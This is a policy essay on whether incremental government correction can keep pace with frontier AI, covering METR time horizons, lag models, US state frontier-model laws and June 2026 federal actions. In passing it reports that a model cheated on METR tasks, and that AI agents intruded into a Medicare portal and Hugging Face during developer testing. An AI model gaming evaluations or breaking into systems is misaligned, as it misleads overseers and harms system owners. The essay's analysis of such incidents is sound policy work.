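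METR's time-horizon measure is also becoming less reliable for the most capable models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A government could not have relied on this measure in mid-2026 to learn how capable the best models were, which also adds to the detection lag.

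If a quantity doubles every T months and the correction lag is L months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) between when the error first shows and when the remedy takes effect. The table gives this factor for two round values of T and for METR's doubling time of 131 days. The figures are illustrative because they assume steady growth throughout the lag.

| Correction lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 131 days |
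|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 7 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 16 times | 48 times |

Halving the lag reduces the growth factor to its square root, so the bottom right figure falls from 48 to 7 when the lag falls from two years to one. The three-month row fits the Medicare case. Between the agent's intrusion and the agency's first question, the task length of the best models would have grown by about two thirds.

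### Following a moving target

Whether small steps can keep up depends on how the best policy changes over time. According to Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, Lindblom treated the speed of change as the size of the steps times their frequency. By that measure, frequent small steps can keep up if the best policy shifts at a constant speed. If it shifts by 2 units a month and the government revises its policy once a year, each revision needs to be able to cover 24 units. The government will always be somewhat behind, but the gap won't grow from year to year.

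If policy can move at most a fixed distance in each cycle, it will eventually fall behind a target that moves exponentially. Suppose the target moves 1 unit in the first policy cycle, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on, while the government can move at most 10 per cycle. The government keeps up fully for four cycles, so its record up to then doesn't show that it will fall behind. It is 6 units behind after the fifth cycle, 28 after the sixth and 82 after the seventh.

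The target for AI policy may not move like this. Task length grows exponentially when measured in hours, but steadily when measured in doublings. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale, has also risen by a fairly steady number of points a year since 2024. The same progress can look explosive or steady depending on the scale, and no scale directly measures how much policy has to change.

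Whether corrections arrive in time depends on how often the technology creates a problem that existing rules don't fit. A rule against using AI to defraud pensioners doesn't need to become stricter just because models can do tasks 48 times as long. A duty to test every new model before release also keeps working as models improve, provided the tests improve too. But a rule that assumes a person reads each answer before anything happens stops working once agents act by themselves. If such problems come every few years, a legislature can address them one at a time. But if one in three doublings of task length creates a new problem, they come about once a year at METR's pace, and a law that takes three years to pass will take effect after about three more have appeared.

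### Strong responses to old information

Reacting harder to make up for a long lag can make things worse. Engineers call a system "closed loop" if it runs with corrective feedback and "open loop" if it runs without it. In a talk published by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC 2018), the speaker argues that more policy should run closed loop. It should, but a closed loop with a delay in it can become unstable. For example, someone using an unfamiliar shower finds the water cold and turns the tap to hot. Nothing happens at first, so they turn it further, and the water that eventually arrives is too hot.

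The simplest model of this has one equation:

x′(t) = −k · x(t − d)

Here x is the error, the distance between the present policy and the policy that would suit. The delay d is the age of the information officials act on plus the time their action takes to take effect. The strength k is the share of the observed error that they try to remove each month. In the equation, the policy moves against the error as it was d months ago.

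The outcome depends on the product k·d. Below about 0.37, the error shrinks steadily toward zero. Between 0.37 and π/2 (about 1.57), policy overshoots and swings back, but the swings die out. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the one before. The limit is π/2 because at that value the information is exactly a quarter of a cycle old, so officials push hardest just as the error reaches zero.

Suppose the delay is 12 months. If officials try to remove 5 percent of the error a month, k·d is 0.6 and policy settles. At 20 percent a month, k·d is 2.4 and policy swings between too strict and too lax, by more each time. Cutting the delay to 6 months lowers k·d to 1.2, which is stable even at 20 percent a month, so a government that wants to respond forcefully has to shorten its delay first.

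That model assumes the problem does not change between corrections. If the error also grows by itself, with doubling time T, no choice of k can control it once the delay exceeds T divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. Beyond that point, a weak response lets the error grow and a strong one causes growing swings. With a doubling time of 131 days, the longest workable delay is about 189 days, or roughly six months. Of the four responses to ChatGPT, only Italy's came within that time.

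The six-month limit depends on the model's assumption that officials respond only to what they last observed. If they responded instead to where the problem will be when the remedy takes effect, the limit would no longer apply, but they would need a forecast they could trust. Muddling through was designed to work without such forecasts, yet it needs them when delays are long and the problem changes quickly. Six months is not a deadline for AI law, because the error in a policy may not double as often as the length of a software task does, and real officials don't follow an equation.

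Delay also harms learning. Cox (2019), in *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks*, compares Lindblom's method with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program adjusts its estimate of each action's value by a fraction of the difference between the expected and actual reward. Cox concludes that sparse, delayed, uncertain or incomplete feedback undermines this kind of learning in organisations, even if everyone involved wants the same thing.

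### Effects that come late or all at once

Organisation theorists had long recommended decentralised, step-by-step methods as the rational response to complex problems. Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, set out four conditions that make these methods less useful. He argued that all four were implicit in the logic of muddling through, and used them to explain why relatively centralised, planned organisations developed in some complex environments.

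Incrementalism depends on seeing the results of each step before taking the next, so it fails when effects appear too late. If a regulator relaxes its testing requirements slightly every six months, and the harm from each relaxation takes 20 months to appear, it will relax them three more times before it sees any harm from the first. Even if it then stops at once, harm from those three later steps will keep appearing for another year and a half.

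Thresholds break it differently. Small steps teach officials something about the next step only if effects grow roughly in line with causes. Take an attack on a computer network that requires 50 actions in a row, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each action right 90 percent of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 95 percent it succeeds about once in 13, and at 99 percent it succeeds three times in five. Officials who judged the danger by counting successful attacks would see almost nothing during the first improvement and would have very little time after the second. (Real agents can retry a failed action, which softens the threshold.)

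Morone and Woodhouse, who had both worked for Lindblom at Yale and dedicated their book to him, began with a similar worry. They expected long delays and enormous uncertainty to have defeated trial and error in the regulation of dangerous technologies. But they found that the United States had suffered no catastrophe and that its regulatory process was "surprisingly intelligent". Part of the explanation was that regulators deliberately tested chemicals and reactor designs instead of only waiting to learn from experience, so they found some problems sooner.

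AI developers and evaluators test models before release, which is probably the best available remedy for effects that appear late. Testing is less useful for detecting thresholds if the models' abilities exceed what the tests can measure, as has happened with METR's tests. The Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions also both happened during developers' own training and testing, so work meant to detect errors sooner caused some of them.

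### The slower clock

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would use a different timescale for these calculations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them, and from the adoption and diffusion of those products through the economy. Methods can improve in months, but diffusion takes far longer because people have to learn new habits and firms have to reorganise their work. Their main precedent is electric power. Factories needed around 40 years to get its full benefit, because owners first had to rebuild the factory floor around many small motors instead of one large steam engine.

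"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption figures overstate how much people use AI. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people, regulation and liability slow adoption further. On this view, AI harms people mainly when organisations use it, and society has decades to adjust.

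If the spread of AI use matters more than the growth of its capabilities, muddling through has much better prospects. Suppose, for illustration, that the use of AI in hospital diagnosis doubles every two years. If a correction takes 24 months, use will have doubled by the time it arrives, while capability will have grown 48-fold. A legislature that looks hopelessly slow compared with capability would therefore be keeping up tolerably with use.

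For many harms, corrections clearly need to keep up only with the adoption of AI, which is slower than its development. A model can't wrongly deny benefits to anyone in North Carolina until an agency there buys it, connects it to the agency's records and lets it influence decisions. Each step takes time and gives the state a chance to intervene.

However, part of the argument weakens after adoption. A factory that installed electric motors in 1915 had to replace them to get better ones, whereas a firm whose staff use an AI assistant gets the next version overnight, without reorganising anything. First use may spread slowly, but the capability available to existing users rises as fast as the frontier advances.

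### Harms that need no wide adoption

The incidents of 2026 are a direct test because adoption played no part in them. The agent in the Medicare portal was working in OpenAI's own training and evaluation, not on a customer's request. One of the models that got into Hugging Face was an internal prototype. Both intrusions could have happened the same way if the rest of the economy had not used AI at all.

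Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mostly downstream, at the point of attack. For instance, people stop fraudulent emails with filters and secure browsers, not by preventing anyone from writing a persuasive message. The Medicare breach fits this argument fairly well. The portal's server would run a stranger's instructions without requiring a password, an old kind of flaw that a human intruder could also have exploited and that can be repaired without an AI law.

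That changes which lag matters, but the lag can still do harm. Defenders have to find and repair their flaws before someone uses AI to find them, and the time they have depends on how fast AI capabilities advance. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that in June 2026 the heads of the security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that the pace of AI could make security outdated in months rather than years. That pace is manageable for a company that patches its systems weekly, but not for a government department that replaces its software once a decade.

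How much time institutions have to respond depends on the harm. Lost jobs, biased decisions and bad medical advice grow with the use of AI, which spreads slowly enough to give institutions time. Intrusions and sabotage require only a handful of capable systems, whether a criminal is running them or the developer has lost track of them. Using AI to build better AI requires adoption by only a few companies, and they are eager to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about most of what AI policy deals with today, but least persuasive about these faster dangers, which worry people most.

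### Whether AI shortens official work

Institutions could also speed up by using AI themselves, though the evidence so far suggests the time savings are modest. The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of a working day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity. The tools in both trials are now old, so the savings may well be larger today.

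Narrower tools do better on suitable tasks. The British government's AI unit built a program called Consult to sort replies to public consultations. On a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, with more than 2,000 replies, it found nearly the same themes as officials. Sorting replies by hand can delay a decision for weeks or months.

In theory, METR's roughly 1,000 test runs for a new model should take about a day. In practice, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to review the runs that software has flagged as possible cheating.

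Much of the delay in the Medicare case was idle time. The email sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day, then four days passed before the agency told the signals directorate, and another week before it contacted OpenAI. An AI system could have flagged the email within seconds, but the agency would still have had to decide whom to call.

Even a limited time saving helps when the target grows exponentially. If officials spend six months of a 24-month process reading, analysing and drafting, and AI halves that time, the process still takes 21 months. But at a doubling time of 131 days, growth during the lag falls from 48 times to about 30. This calculation holds the doubling time fixed. It may shorten, because developers also use AI to build their next models and have fewer consultation periods and votes to wait for.

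## Adjustment among many decision-makers

A legislature that is slow to notice its own mistake may soon hear about it from someone the mistake has hurt. Lindblom built a theory on this in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), his main account of partisan mutual adjustment. According to Wikisum's *Lindblom*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, the parties have no coordinator and need no dominant common purpose or rules that fully settle their dealings with one another. Pedestrians adjust to each other in this way when they pass on the right.

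Lindblom listed many ways for a party to adjust. It can fit its own decision around what others have already decided. It can also try to change what others do by bargaining with them, persuading them, compensating them, or acting first so that they have to plan around the result.

Each party knows its own interest better than a central planner would. When a decision threatens that interest, the party objects, and the official responsible usually changes the decision, because the party's votes, money or cooperation may matter later. The change may upset another party, which then objects too. Over time the policy becomes one that most of the parties can accept, even if nobody would have designed it. The argument depends on Lindblom's claim that nearly every important interest has a watchdog, since nobody will object when a decision threatens an interest that has no representative.

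Wikisum notes that Lindblom's argument conflicts with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs and three options for AI companies: audits, incident reports or no rule. The first bloc ranks them in that order. The second ranks reports first, then no rule, then audits. The third ranks no rule first, then audits, then reports. In head-to-head votes, audits beat reports, reports beat no rule, and no rule beats audits, each by two blocs to one. Whatever the legislature chooses, a majority would prefer something else, so the outcome may depend on the order of the votes.

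### Three state laws

State AI law in the United States is a good test of the theory, because Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and that almost 150 became law. They dealt with subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision systems, and only a few concerned the most capable models.

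The laws on frontier models grew out of a veto. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rejected SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency, and that the sponsor of the vetoed bill returned with a much lighter bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025 as SB 53 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

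New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's wording. Illinois then drew on both laws for SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place the most extensive duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the main clauses, using the New York text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

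| Clause | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Ten topics, reviewed every year | The same ten topics, described "in detail" | The same ten topics |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred |
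| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | As in California | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years, with a share of the running costs | Every year, with a share of the running costs |
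| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York took California's framework clause and its revenue threshold. It kept the 72-hour deadline from its own earlier bill and added registration and a company-funded office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois copied the deadline, the registration and the higher penalties from New York, and the whistleblower protection from California. It also required risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

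Illinois's largest addition, the annual audit, revived an idea that had failed in two other legislatures. Legislators had put outside evaluation into early versions of the RAISE Act and, for a few months in 2025, into SB 53, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that it survived in neither. If a single national legislature had been deciding, one rejection might have applied to the whole country.

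Each state also adjusted to a possible federal law. If the federal government creates an equivalent reporting rule, state officials can let companies comply with it instead of the state rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it requires independent audits.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "a de facto national compliance standard". An earlier alert from another law firm, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called New York's version "another unique state standard". The difference may not matter much to a company, which can usually satisfy all three laws by following the strictest version of each clause.

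However, some of the seemingly spontaneous agreement among the laws was worked out beforehand. CSIS found that important state lawmakers coordinated their efforts, and that the same companies, experts and advocacy groups took part in several of the negotiations.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, then dropped the moratorium. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, describes another failed attempt that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. He thinks a single influential legislator could easily block such attempts.

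President Donald Trump then acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The funding included broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Leicht reports that experts dispute this order's legality. Hochul signed the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois passed its stricter law half a year later.

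Leicht also explains that Congress was slow to replace the state laws because Democrats there expected to get little more from a federal law than California and New York had already given them. Even so, a bipartisan draft in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, borrowed its core requirements from the state laws. It would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

The theory describes events well up to this point. Congress never decided on a national policy for frontier AI, yet the largest developers will soon face something close to one. The states corrected what they saw as excesses in earlier bills, and federal legislators learned from the states.

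### Interests without a watchdog

This bargaining left out some of the people the laws affect. CSIS says voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process that shaped these laws and their international counterparts. Foreigners also had no vote on the federal directive of June 2026 that barred non-citizens from using two Anthropic models.

The reporting rules show the gap. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. If a Californian company's model damages a system in Australia, the law does not require anyone to tell the Australians. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

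Future people can't vote, sue or lobby. Some researchers and advocacy groups try to speak for them, and the laws' focus on catastrophes suggests that these advocates have had some success. But they are weaker watchdogs than the interested party would be, because people born in 2100 can't correct them for misjudging their interests, as a trade association's members can.

An interest can also lack a watchdog because too many people share it. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $20 million each and be worth 50 cents to each of 330 million Americans. The total benefit of $165 million exceeds the total cost of $100 million. But each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist against the rule, while hardly anyone will write a letter to support it for the sake of 50 cents.

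### The privileged position of business

In *Politics and Markets* (1977) Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in market democracies. Companies decide where to invest, whom to hire and what to build. Officials can forbid some of these things, but they can't order a company to invest, so they have to give it reasons to. Voters punish governments for lost jobs, so officials look after business even when nobody lobbies them. Companies can also spend far more than most groups on ordinary politics. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* he added that mutual adjustment is weak or absent on the biggest issues, such as corporate autonomy, because business has so much influence on what people think is open to debate.

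The state laws fit this account fairly well. The duty to publish a safety framework passed in all three states, and according to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic had also offered legislators a model transparency law. Provisions that would have let someone overrule a developer did much worse. Neither California's proposed shutdown requirement nor a clause in an early version of the RAISE Act that would have stopped companies from deploying models that were too risky became law. CSIS attributes such losses to industry opposition and concern that the provisions were too prescriptive.

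New York's maximum penalties were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they were cut to $1 million and $3 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, a first fine is now at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company can be fined for breaking its safety framework, but it writes the framework itself, which gives it some reason to avoid precise promises. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

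Not every concession shows the power of business. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and vague duties are a problem in a law. Illinois also kept its audits. Political spending doesn't always work. When an industry-backed group campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, Leicht thought the attacks gave Bores a lot of free publicity.

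Still, the states bargained over how companies should document and report risks, and hardly discussed whether a company may build a given system at all. This is close to what Lindblom would have predicted.

### Rules that pile up

Mutual adjustment produces new rules more easily than it removes old ones. The political scientists Christian Adam, Steffen Hurka, Christoph Knill and Yves Steinebach (2022) connect incrementalism with "policy accumulation", in which governments add policies faster than agencies can carry them out. Legislators get credit for passing a law but leave an agency to find the staff to implement it. Repeal is harder because every rule has gained defenders.

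Suppose an agency has just enough staff to apply its 20 rules. Each year the legislature repeals one rule and adds ten, each of which may be a good idea. The agency's budget grows enough each year to cover three more rules. After five years there are 65 rules and staff for 35, so the agency can properly apply only about 54 percent of them.

State laws on frontier AI are new, but the work they create is already increasing. Each of the three states requires a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. Once all three laws fully apply, a company on the standard schedule could owe twelve summaries a year to three different offices. Those offices will need staff who can evaluate them. New York and Illinois charge companies for the cost of administration, which should help with funding but doesn't supply expertise. Illinois delayed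 its audits to 2028, and MultiState points out that this leaves about a year and a half to build the auditing profession the law depends on.

The pile of rules also weakens the watchdogs. An advocacy group with four employees can follow one bill closely, but it can't follow 1,200.

### Developers as parties

Frontier developers have to adjust to one another as well as to governments. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently.

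Restraint by one company may also achieve little while its rivals carry on, because the world first faces a dangerous capability when the fastest developer reaches it. Suppose three companies would reach it on days 300, 303 and 310, and any company that delays its next model to work on security loses 42 days. If only the fastest company delays, the capability still arrives on day 303, three days later than it otherwise would have.

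| Who delays | First company to arrive | Postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 300 | None |
| The leader | Day 303 | 3 days |
| The leader and the runner-up | Day 310 | 10 days |
| All three | Day 342 | 42 days |

A six-week delay by one company gives the world no extra time if another company was going to be first, and the full six weeks if the delaying company's lead is longer than that. The effect is smaller still if the company keeps improving its methods during the delay, because it then loses less than six weeks. These dates are invented, but any close race will produce a similar pattern.

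A company that delays alone therefore gains the world very little time and bears most of the burden. Most of the benefit comes when the last serious competitor joins, as with the international training limit discussed earlier. Mutual adjustment works badly for this kind of problem. In Lindblom's examples, a party that gives something up usually gets something back, but here a rival gains by carrying on while the other company waits. A delay can still be worthwhile, since six weeks of security work makes a company's own model safer whatever its rivals do, and other companies may find it easier to follow than to go first.

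*How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when developers in a jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability, so more than one company has to take part. The blogger Zvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that pacing will require cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments, and that they have to lay the groundwork in advance. He also quotes OpenAI as accepting that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress. That gives the companies something to bargain about, although it is much easier to accept that a delay may be needed one day than to accept one now.

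### Spreading errors and keeping experiments

Defenders of fragmented government can reasonably reply that a mistake in one state's law affects fewer people than a mistake in a national law, and leaves other states' laws to compare it with. Suppose each of three states has a 30 percent chance of writing a law that misses some serious danger. The chance that all three miss it is 2.7 percent if they make their mistakes independently, but 30 percent if two of them copy the third.

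The states copied a good deal, including the definition of a critical safety incident. In all three laws, it covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if any of these causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, almost certainly meets none of these tests, so neither the 15-day deadline nor the 72-hour one would have applied in any of the three states.

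Where the laws differ, they could still work as experiments, but only limited ones, because the same companies operate in every state. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and comparing Illinois with its neighbours might show whether audits find problems that published frameworks conceal. However, an audit done for Illinois may change how a company behaves in every state. A developer that has to report to New York within 72 hours will probably tell California at about the same time, so nobody will learn how well California's 15-day deadline works alone.

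The results will also take a while. The first public summaries of incidents are due in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. If Congress passed a three-year suspension of such laws in 2027, it could stop the Illinois audits before the first one began.

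## Long periods of little change and sudden bursts

A national law that replaced the state laws on frontier AI, or a three-year suspension of them, would be a far larger step than any federal AI policy so far. Incrementalism implies that steps of that size hardly ever happen. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner think they happen too often for the theory to be right. In 1993 they proposed punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of near-stability give way to short bursts of large change. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) turned the idea into a statistical test of incrementalism.

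### The bell-curve test

Scholars had argued for decades about how large a change has to be before it stops being incremental. Jones and Baumgartner avoid the question by looking at all the changes together. If this year's policy is last year's policy plus an adjustment that nobody can predict, then

P(t) = P(t − 1) + e(t)

where P is the policy and e is a random step. Each step has many small causes: a lobby gains an ally, a forecast changes, a committee chair retires. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences, none of which dominates, roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A researcher who plots many years of changes should therefore see mostly modest ones, fewer large ones and practically no enormous ones. In a bell curve, a value five standard deviations from the average turns up about once in 1.7 million cases. Economic growth doesn't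 spoil the test. The typical American programme has grown by about 4 percent a year since 1947, which moves the centre of the curve without altering its shape.

Jones and Baumgartner applied the test to federal budget authority (the spending that Congress allows) from 1947 to 2003. They calculated the yearly percentage change in each budget category, adjusted for inflation, and pooled the categories because the series for each one is fairly short. Far more of the changes were close to the average, and far more were huge, than in a bell curve. Other researchers found the same pattern in the budgets of American cities, Texas school districts, Danish local authorities and the British and German governments.

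The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis. It is calculated by raising each value's distance from the average to the fourth power, averaging the results and dividing by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives extreme values much more weight. For example, one agency's budget might rise by 10 percent in nine years and fall by 10 percent in nine others, while another's stays the same for 16 years, rises by 30 percent once and falls by 30 percent once. Both sets of changes have a standard deviation of 10 percent, but the kurtosis is 1 for the first agency and 9 for the second. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

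### Too many warnings and too little attention

Lobbyists, think tanks and agencies race to supply officials in Washington with information, so officials have plenty of it but too little attention to give it. Ideally, they would combine all the warning signs into an index, give each a sensible weight and respond in proportion. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this by adding up five random variables, each with a very lopsided or otherwise odd distribution. With equal weights, the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost the same as a bell curve's 3. This suggests that even if wars and financial crises come suddenly, officials who paid balanced attention to everything would change policy fairly smoothly.

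Kurtosis rose to 5.65 when one variable got 80 percent of the weight and the other four got 5 percent each. Jones and Baumgartner think real officials behave more like this, fixing on one indicator and trusting it long after it has stopped being useful, while errors build up in everything they ignore. Eventually something forces them to look, and they overcorrect. Before photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib appeared, American policymakers had plenty of information about problems in the prison but treated it as irrelevant to the occupation of Iraq.

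Institutions make the pattern stronger. A weak signal has no effect if passing a law takes hearings, votes and the consent of people who can block it. But when a signal is strong enough, opponents may give up and others may join in and push for even more. Jones and Baumgartner represent this by cubing the signal, so that doubling its strength produces eight times the response. Cubing normally distributed signals once raised the kurtosis from 3 to 36. Cubing them twice, once for limited attention and once for institutions, raised it to 977. These figures depend largely on a few extreme draws. Another run with a single cube gave 39, and the exact value is about 46. The choice of a cube is arbitrary. When they used a square root for limited attention, so that officials responded strongly at first and then calmed down, kurtosis fell to 2.5.

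In their last simulation, signals that the government ignores accumulate. If pressure on a problem grows by 1 point a year and a legislature won't act until it exceeds 3, the legislature does nothing for three years and makes a four-point change in the fourth. The simulated signals are random, so pressure can also fall, and the government can respond partially to signals below the threshold. With a high threshold and a 40 percent partial response, a million rounds gave a kurtosis of 371. With a full response to every signal, the threshold had no effect and kurtosis returned to 3. The simulated curve closely resembled the budget curve, which had an even sharper peak and fatter tails.

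### What the fat tails can prove

Lindblom never predicted a bell curve. That prediction requires officials to respond to the sum of many causes, which Jones and Baumgartner call a hidden assumption of the standard incremental model. Lindblom's officials ignore important consequences and attend to whatever is going wrong. They sound more like the officials in the simulation, who fixate on an indicator, than like people calculating an index. Jones and Baumgartner partly concede the point. The tall peak in their data shows an even stronger pull towards existing policy than a bell curve would, and they conclude that the incrementalists "got it right but told only half the story".

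Pooling can also produce fat tails by itself. Suppose yearly changes follow a perfect bell curve within each programme, with a standard deviation of 5 percent in half the programmes and 25 percent in the other half. The pooled changes then have a kurtosis of about 5.6, almost the same as in the simulation in which one signal got most of the weight. Either explanation could produce pooled data of this shape, so Jones and Baumgartner go too far in saying that any departure from a bell curve rules out incrementalism as the full explanation.

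The enormous changes are still a problem for Lindblom's theory, whatever the exact shape of the distribution. Officials who considered only options close to present policy would not double a programme's budget in a year. Lindblom can be right about the great majority of decisions and still fail to explain the few that most change what a government does.

Budgets are also an imperfect guide to laws. Researchers can measure how much a budget changes each year, but nobody can say by what percentage SB 53 changed California's policy on AI. Congress has to pass some kind of budget but can put off AI legislation indefinitely. If Jones and Baumgartner are right that friction causes bursts, lawmaking should be more punctuated than budgeting, because laws are harder to pass. They also expect federalism to make policy less punctuated, because opponents find it harder to block action in many places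 at once. So far AI policy fits both expectations, since three states have passed and adjusted laws on frontier models while Congress has passed none.

### A different forecast for AI

If Lindblom is right, a government that lacks a good policy on advanced AI should get closer to one through a series of modest corrections. If Jones and Baumgartner are right, it will mostly do too little and then, at a moment nobody can predict, do a great deal very quickly. The size of that response would depend on how much pressure had built up over the years, but it would address whatever problem the latest shock involved. A government that had neglected both cyberattacks and biological weapons might pass a sweeping law about whichever caused the first disaster.

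An average correction lag would then be misleading. If three problems each wait 60 months for a remedy and a fourth waits one month, the average is about 45 months, which matches none of the actual waits.

The political scientist John Kingdon called a brief chance to pass a large measure a "policy window". In his account, a window opens when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. Watney thinks one or more such windows are possible, if not likely, in AI policy in the coming years. His possible triggers include a major cyberattack, evidence that a company's internal systems are misaligned, a child safety crisis and a surprising leap by a Chinese developer. He expects the changes that follow to matter much more than the incremental ones before them.

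### June 2026

The closest American AI policy has come so far to a sudden burst began with an ordinary compromise. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but he pulled back because he worried that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The version he signed on 2 June made the testing voluntary and cut the period to 30 days.

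The White House published that version as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to design the arrangement, but ten days in, the government took a much larger step.

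| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government bars all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them worldwide |
| 25 June | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 |
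| 26 June | OpenAI starts a limited preview, and the Commerce Department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | Date OpenAI sets for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, took effect immediately and gave no specific details of the security concern. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The executive order didn't prevent this, because its licensing clause means only that the section on frontier models doesn't authorise a mandatory scheme,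 and the government used its export-control powers instead.

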